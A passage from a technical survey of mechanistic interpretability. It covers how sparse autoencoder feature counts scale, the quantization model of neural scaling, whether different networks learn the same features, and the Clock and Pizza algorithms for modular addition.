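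### Curved features that absorb latents

A third possibility is that many latents cover different stretches of one continuous feature, as when a dictionary splits the circle of last digits into separate latents. Such a feature is called a manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this does to the count. They treat training as a way of dividing N latents among the features so as to minimise the total loss:

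> loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature. If features are simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most frequent features. But if a feature lies on a circle, extra latents can keep reducing its loss a little by covering shorter arcs. Adding another latent to a common circular feature may then reduce the total loss more than giving a rare feature its first latent.

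For the calculation, they assume that the frequency of features falls with rank as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. The number of features that receive at least one latent, D(N), then follows one of two rules:

> D(N) ∝ N, if α < β
>
> D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)), if β < α

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the second rule is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. Even a single manifold can take up most of the latents. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents covered the manifold. Counting each latent as a feature would greatly overcount the manifold and miss many rare features.

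Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries are like this. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents on spheres with more dimensions. When they let the distance vary, as it does if a feature can be weakly or strongly active, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. They consider the second case more realistic and say it is probably the strongest argument against their own worry.

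Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Latents that share a small manifold should point in nearly the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries point in nearly the same direction as another, but a meaningful fraction in an InceptionV1 dictionary do, although some of those may be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate α from latent frequencies in the Gemma dictionaries. The frequencies fell with rank at slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is 1 + α, so these values would imply a negative α, which their model does not cover.

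### Dictionary size and the remaining error

Researchers have measured how accurately a dictionary rebuilds activations much more thoroughly than they have counted features. The main law dates from 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and fitted the error of such dictionaries by a formula:

> L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

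The dictionary has n latents, of which k are active at a time. The first term shrinks as n grows, and B(k) is the error that remains however large the dictionary gets.

The exponents can be small. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted the error on numerical representations of paper abstracts as n^−0.12 for astronomy and n^−0.13 for computer science, where n is the number of latents. If those fits continued to hold, halving the error would take about 320 times as many latents for astronomy and 210 times as many for computer science. A survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), reports that larger language models also need more latents to reach the same error with the same number active. This doesn't show whether the number of latents has to grow as fast as the model.

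In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Many of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
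| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. This does not show that Sonnet was running out of features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and a latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead in their test. The three dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

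Larger dictionaries mostly add rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. In general, the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be to give it its own latent. Dangerous knowledge that is also rare is therefore among the last to get a latent.

Finding rare features also takes more data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) notes that a feature with probability p is missing from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)^U. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens, a million samples will miss it 37% of the time, while ten million almost never will. If it occurs once in 100 million tokens, ten million samples will miss it 90% of the time. Training repeatedly on stored activations saves computation but can't reveal a feature that none of them contain.

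Gao and colleagues fitted their law at only one layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted it layer by layer, using 844 public dictionaries for all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied between layers, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than a layer's depth did. On artificial surfaces, the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew if the surface had more dimensions. More error remained at the largest dictionary size if the surface was more curved, since a few straight directions can only approximate a curve. In the real models, most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor below which the error would not fall, so the evidence for a floor comes from only a few layers.

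When an SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, the remaining error can raise the model's loss several times more than random error of the same size, according to earlier findings cited by Zaher and colleagues. Other researchers had found that the nonlinear part of the error in Gemma 2's middle layers stayed about the same while dictionaries grew tenfold. That part belongs to the residue in the effort formula.

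### The quantization model

Two years before the work on manifolds, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had approached the count from a different direction. The average error, or loss, of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters. The quantization model explains this by assuming that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. Each is a fact, an algorithm or some other skill, which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency of use follows a power law:

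> p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of predictions that use the k-th most common skill, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that the loss on a prediction is b if the network lacks the skill and a if it has the skill. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

> L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The fraction n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)) is the uncovered share, the proportion of predictions that need a skill beyond the first n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for n ≈ N/C skills. The loss above the minimum then falls as a power law, N^−α.

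On these assumptions, a network with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills. If training data is the limiting factor instead, the number of skills grows as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the number of training examples. With α = 0.083, ten times as much data gives 8.4 times as many skills, which is still nearly proportional.

Halving the uncovered share takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills, so the smaller α is, the more skills are needed. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 on six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the curve, and cite an earlier estimate of 0.076. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.34 in a 2022 study of how to train models efficiently. The other columns in the table are calculated from the formulas.

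| Exponent α | Share left uncovered by the first million skills | Increase needed to halve it | Total skills then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 34% | about 9,100 times | 9.1 billion |
| 0.083 | 30% | about 4,200 times | 4.2 billion |
| 0.34 | 0.8% | about 8 times | 7.7 million |

At the two lower exponents, a complete explanation looks hopeless without a way to explain many skills at once. At 0.34, the tail of rare skills is short enough that a large project might cover nearly all use. Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and the quantization formula also describes only the loss above a minimum, so their exponent of 0.34 is arguably the better one here.

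Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the distribution of skills directly, by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping them by gradient, the direction in which each prediction would push the model's parameters. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of 1.24, whereas an α of 0.083 predicts 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. But the measurement is far too imprecise to settle the question, because a slope of 1.24 means an α of 0.24, at which halving the uncovered share takes 18 times as many skills rather than 4,200 times as many.

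The strongest support for the model comes from an artificial task with 500 separate subtasks of known frequency. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and learned each one quite suddenly. In language models, the loss on most tokens falls gradually as models grow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens draw on many skills, but concede that learning may simply be gradual and that skills probably depend on one another. The model also assumes that every skill needs the same capacity. If later skills can reuse parts of earlier ones, they may need fewer parameters each, and the number of skills would then grow faster than the network.

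Later researchers still use the model but have found gaps in it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to networks trained on the same text several times. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on both the parameters and the amount of unique text. If the unique text runs out, the number of skills grows more slowly than the network, but only because the extra parameters add little new ability.

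The number of skills a network learns can grow linearly without the number of types of skill doing the same. Knowing the capital of France and knowing the capital of Peru could be separate quanta, since a language model can learn one without the other, but a single mechanism may retrieve both. Michaud and colleagues write that understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta. The time this takes depends on how many quanta are facts of a familiar kind and how many need their own explanation, and their model does not predict either number.

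### The incompressibility objection

Some critics think the list of features is bound to be too long. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation of about a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They add that a summary loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks often lie in these cases. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons than work upwards from individual parts.

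Olah's database comparison suggests that a well-organised explanation could be usable even if it were longer than the network. That would contradict the assumption, in the argument about length, that a useful explanation must be short enough to hold in one's head. Some partial explanations are already longer than the network. The largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained has 98,304 latents, each with an input and an output direction of 768 numbers. That comes to 151 million numbers for one layer, while the whole model has about 124 million parameters. The dictionary is useful because only a small number of its entries are active on any one piece of text, and a researcher can look those up.

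The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. If α is 0.083, the skills beyond the first million account for 30% of all predictions, but the model uses each of them less than once in 40 million predictions. An auditor who samples text at random is unlikely to find any particular one of these skills. The auditor would have to search the dictionary by its labels, which can be wrong, as some labels for arithmetic latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku were at first.

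## Whether different networks learn the same features

Labelling the latents of a large model takes a lot of work, and its developer will eventually replace the model. If the new model has the same features, researchers can keep the labels. *Zoom In* proposed that different networks learn the same features, based on a few low-level features in image networks. Researchers have since compared language models unit by unit, and how much agreement they find depends heavily on what they count as a match.

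### How to match features

Two networks have no common numbering. Neuron 512 in one has nothing to do with neuron 512 in the other, and a direction in one network's activation space has no meaning in the other's. But both networks can read the same text. Researchers record how active every unit is at each token and look for units that are active together. For each unit i in network A, they take its highest correlation with any unit j in network B:

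> mᵢ = max over j of corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the score of unit i, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the two units' activations over all the tokens.

The score can be too high because it is the highest of many correlations, and with half a million candidates, some will correlate with unit i by luck. For example, two units correlate perfectly if each is active on only one token in the sample and it is the same token. A high score therefore means little until researchers know how high units with no real correspondence would score.

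The score can also be too low. Suppose A has one latent for the word "the" and B has four, each covering a quarter of the cases. If the latents are either on or off, the best correlation between A's latent and any one of B's is only about 0.5, although B's four together carry the same information as A's one.

Several units in A can also have the same best match in B. To prevent this, researchers can use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The algorithm gives every unit a partner, however poor, so they need a cutoff for what counts as a match. If both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare the latents' directions without running text through the model. A latent that corresponds to a combination of latents in the other dictionary will still seem to have no counterpart.

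A third approach compares whole activation spaces instead of individual units. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks arrange a set of inputs in the same overall way. Mutual nearest neighbours measures local similarity. For each input, it finds the ten closest inputs in each network and counts how many are on both lists. Neither measure shows which features the networks share, and two spaces can agree well overall while differing on something rare.

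These measures need a baseline too. To get one, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle one network's inputs, so that a photo of a dog might be paired with the caption for a bridge, and compute the score again. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks share about 1% of each input's ten nearest neighbours. CKA's chance level rises with network width, so wide networks score as similar even if they have nothing in common.

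### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others. For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four copies, beat the baseline by more than 0.5.

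Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

The neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret and fell into a small number of families. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a recurring neuron responds to the letter itself and, less strongly, to words beginning with it. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to places in Canada.

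In the later layers, nearly every universal neuron affects the prediction of a particular set of tokens. For instance, some make a year between 1700 and 2050 more likely as the next token, while others make it less likely. A few neurons have more general effects. One hardly changes the ranking of possible next tokens but makes the model less certain about all of them. Another makes an attention head attend to the start of the text, which largely switches the head off.

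These conditions were favourable, since only the starting weights differed. Even so, 1.3% is weak evidence against universality, because superposition could let two networks spread identical features over their neurons differently. The experiment does show that neurons are a poor unit for a catalogue of features.

### A transformer and a network without attention

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used SAE latents instead, and compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba has no attention heads. It reads a text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary, called a state, which it updates with each new token. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they then used a million tokens of web text to find the most strongly correlated latent anywhere in Mamba.

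To judge the result, they made two easier comparisons. One was with a Pythia model trained from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and the other was with a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

| Pythia-160M latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
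| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowers the average similarity by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 comes from the SAEs, because it also appears when the model is compared with itself. The same test on individual neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

More than 30% of the Pythia latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these were mostly very simple latents that responded to a single word, suffix, digit or punctuation mark. More complex latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but correlate less because different examples activate them most. Both models were also trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so agreement about single tokens is the least surprising kind. The similarity is real, but the evidence for it is strongest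 for simple latents, which are already the easiest to explain.

The two models also handle induction in much the same way, but with different timing. In the transformer, a previous-token head records at "Sally" that the word before was "Aunt". Mamba instead uses a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. In layer 17, the convolution combines "Aunt" and "Sally" one token later, at the token after "Sally", and writes the pair into the state. When "Aunt" comes up again, the model retrieves "Sally" from the state.

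Wang, Ge and colleagues regard this as the same algorithm, though they compared the circuits only qualitatively and could not explain Mamba's one-token delay. Someone who knew the transformer circuit would know to look for a step that links neighbouring words, but would look in the wrong place.

### Two dictionaries for one network

The first row of the table complicates comparisons between networks. If two SAEs find different features in the same network, then when a feature in one network has no match in another, researchers can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the networks or the SAEs.

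Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the two SAEs, once by the directions that detect latents and once by the directions that latents write. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M.

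The share of latents without a counterpart falls only slowly with more runs. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. At least one of these unmatched latents is interpretable. It responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words.

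The finding that 42% of features are shared and the average correlation of 0.81 that Wang, Ge and colleagues found for the same small model can both be true. Wang, Ge and colleagues gave credit for partial matches, let several latents share a partner and searched every layer. They also used an older type of SAE, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable.

Dependence on the seed is a serious objection to a catalogue of features. If many latents depend on the seed, they can't all be the network's own features, and a catalogue of them would partly record accidents of SAE training. Overlap was also lower for larger dictionaries, which larger models need. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, but not an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

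### What the unstable latents have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

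The reconstruction and the model's predictions depend mostly on the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of latents from the reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Even so, deleting the unstable ones barely affected either, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable latents also tend to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

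Many unstable latents seem to be different descriptions of the same subspace. If the network represents some features in a small subspace, one SAE may learn one set of directions for it and another SAE a different set. Similarly, axes pointing north and east or northeast and northwest describe a plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this and found that the space covered by one run's unstable latents fitted the other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as its own.

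They also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region is not very small. By their measure, the unstable latents occupy 59% to 65% of the available dimensions (about 450 to 500 of 768), compared with about 80% for the stable ones. They also caution that some unstable latents may arise in other ways.

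As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A latent's reappearance is therefore better evidence that it reflects something the model learned than a good description of it is.

This weakens the objection considerably, at least for GPT-2. The network constrains what SAEs find, and researchers can tell which latents to trust by training several SAEs and keeping the latents that recur. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The older type had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the type used in the main experiment.

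A catalogue needs separate entries to label, and a subspace with no preferred directions doesn't provide them, even if it recurs in every run. Unstable latents have little effect on average predictions, but they may still matter, because a latent for a rare and dangerous subject would also have a small average effect. Nobody has repeated the 96-run experiment on a model the size of Llama 3 8B, where the overlap between two runs was lowest.

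### Why networks agree about numbers

Numbers are the best-studied case of agreement between language models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They put the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves. Every system they examined had strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, Mamba models, and word vectors that predate large language models.

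The same waves appear in the training text itself. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs there, and the counts also have peaks at 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often. So the agreement could come from the text alone, even if the models have learned nothing useful about numbers.

To find out, they trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and a recent recurrent network scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind, scored no better than guessing, even though its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

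This is possible because a wave of period 10 means only that the average embedding of numbers ending in 3, for example, differs from that of numbers ending in 4. If numbers ending in 3 also differ greatly from one another, the two groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that the groups cannot be separated without the wave, but that the wave does not guarantee separation, however strong it is.

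The researchers then altered the training text to find out what separates the groups. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the waves, but the classifier did no better than chance. Moving the numbers into unrelated passages lowered the classifier's score substantially, and so did limiting each passage to one or two numbers. Models evidently learn the useful structure from how numbers occur with words and with one another. The architecture matters too. An LSTM also learned this structure once they added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer.

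Nearly all existing models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters separate the groups almost perfectly, so a researcher can reasonably expect to find this feature in a new model. But a matching pattern may come from the data, and it doesn't show that two models can use it in the same way. This caution also applies to the countdown curves found in both Llama and Claude.

### The same constructs in different layers

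Whether two networks share features can also be several questions at once. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026), a preprint on code models, separates which concepts get their own neurons from where those neurons are and how their number changes from layer to layer. It compares two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 programming constructs in Python and 57 in Rust.

To find the neurons for a construct such as the for loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contain the construct but otherwise differ, and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. Some of these neurons might respond only to the word "for", so Wilam excluded any that were also active on prompts with the word in a comment or a variable name. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the construct.

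| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Which constructs have the most specific circuitry? | The models partly agree (rank correlation 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust) |
| Which layers carry the clearest signal? | Around 17 to 19 in Qwen, 6 to 7 in DeepSeek |
| How does the number of neurons change over the layers? | An early spike for some Python keywords in Qwen, a gradual rise from about layer 10 in DeepSeek |

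Wilam concludes that networks learn the same content but organise it differently. The evidence doesn't quite support the claim about content, because two models can devote a similar share of neurons to the for loop without representing it in the same way. The similarity may also come more from the programming languages than from the models, since Wilam reports that constructs with less ambiguous keywords get more specific circuitry.

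The difference in layers is harder to explain away, since each model used similar layers for both languages. It also contrasts with the earlier comparisons, where matching neurons and latents tended to lie at a similar relative depth. One possible reason is the fixed cutoff for counting a neuron as active, which could favour different layers in the two models if their activations differ in size. Two models are too few to show which pattern is usual, but a catalogue that lists a feature in layer 18 can't be trusted in a new model without a check.

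### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data. Their evidence included language models and image models whose representations seemed to grow more alike with scale.

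Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 captioned images, and corrected the scores for chance similarity. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. The correction accounts for this by also taking the best score among all pairs of layers on shuffled data.

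The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The networks' representations become more alike in which inputs are close to one another, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the interpretation is still open, because the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

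Two networks can agree about neighbours, for example by both placing dogs near wolves, without having the same features for either animal. There is some sign that matching neighbours and matching features are connected, though. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that neighbours usually matched better when it compared SAE latents instead of the original activations, especially between models of different types.

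### What a shared catalogue would contain

The closest thing to a working catalogue is a single dictionary for several models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained one for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same latents. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first split it into pieces that end at the same point for every model. During training, a latent active for one model also has to help reconstruct the activations of the other three.

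The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83% for dictionaries trained on each model separately. Given the same piece of text, each model separately activates 128 latents, and on average about 59 of them are common to all four models. New models can be added without changing the dictionary. For one model, released by a different developer after the dictionary was trained, the shared dictionary worked about as well as the model's own dictionary.

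Part of this agreement comes from the method, which rewards the models for using the latents in the same way. But the labels were not used in training, and they carried over quite well between models. Among latents whose label fitted clearly in at least one model, the average clarity score across the four models was 0.85 out of 1. Only 17% of the latents met that condition, although clear labels were no more common in separate dictionaries than in the shared one.

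A catalogue like this would cover frequent words, grammar, common topics and probably the basic properties of numbers. A researcher could learn from it what a latent responds to, but much less about how the model uses that latent. Ognev and colleagues scored each latent's effect on the output in every model, and the scores correlated at only 0.48 on average between models. The catalogue would also omit where and in what order a model computes things, and the fifth of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain.

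It could also lack many rare features without anyone noticing, because the scores average over all tokens and rare features hardly affect them. In the effort formula, finding the same 1,000 types in a second network saved only about 2% of the work unless the residue recurred as well. The comparisons so far provide good evidence that the types recur, but very little that the residue does. They also cover mostly small models and English text. Ognev and colleagues took their main results from a layer about 85% of the way through each model. When they used a middle layer instead, one model's latents reconstructed the others' activations with different accuracy.

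## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Two networks can share features and still use them differently. To check for this, researchers train small networks on a single mathematical operation. They can run such a network on every possible input and sometimes work out its algorithm from the weights.

The usual operation is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus, as when counting months past December. With a modulus of 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add.

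### The Clock: adding angles

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solves this task. It places the numbers round a circle, so that each one becomes an angle, and then adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm. With p for the modulus, it has three steps:

> 1. point for a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p
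>
> 2. cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
>
>    sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
>
> 3. score of c = cos w(a+b−c)

The frequency k is the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes around the circle. Step 2 is necessary because the network stores a point's coordinates, not its angle. In step 3, the correct answer scores 1 and every other number scores less.

With a modulus of 7, the correct answer to 5 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point at 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows each candidate answer's score at the three possible frequencies.

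| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer here, but with 59 numbers on the circle, the right answer would score 1 and its two neighbours 0.994. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap.

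### The Pizza: averaging points

Step 2 multiplies numbers that come from the two inputs. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with a modulus of 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight.

The fixed-attention network also placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding the angles:

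> midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the outer brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. In the modulus-7 example, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°. 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 7, and their midpoint lies directly opposite, at 51.4°. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. The algorithm is called Pizza because the area nearest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

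To ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, the network needs absolute values, and a pair of ordinary neurons can produce those. A simple version of the calculation uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which also doubles the angle and so turns half the sum back into the sum. The resulting score is

> score of c ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example, that distance is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 3 + 6, although both sums give 2. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a network using a single circle can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they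 left it with three.

They used the extra factor to tell the two algorithms apart:

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention | What the algorithms predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry (1 means that small changes to either number's point affect the scores in the same way) | 0.99 | 0.33 | High for Pizza, which adds the points; lower for Clock, which multiplies their coordinates |
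| Distance irrelevance (0 means that the right answer's score depends only on the gap between the two numbers) | 0.17 | 0.85 | Low for Pizza, high for Clock |

The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each of three isolated circles, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. By this account, a small change in design leads to a different algorithm for the same task.

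Most of their networks were not clear cases of either. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circularity, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

### One method, many choices

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, such that every element can be undone. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and its rule is to do one rearrangement after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

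Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used such groups to test universality. They proposed that networks solve all of these tasks with a single method based on representations. In this mathematical sense, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element:

> ρ(a) · ρ(b) = ρ(ab)
>
> score of c = trace of ρ(abc⁻¹)

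The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ also undoes ab, which leaves the identity matrix, whose trace is at least as large as that of any other matrix in the representation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the Clock is a special case in which each frequency is a separate representation.

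In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, trained on S5, two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. One is the sign, which is +1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other, the standard representation, represents each rearrangement as a 4 × 4 matrix. When they replaced the neurons' outputs with the matrix entries that their method predicts, the network's error fell by 70%.

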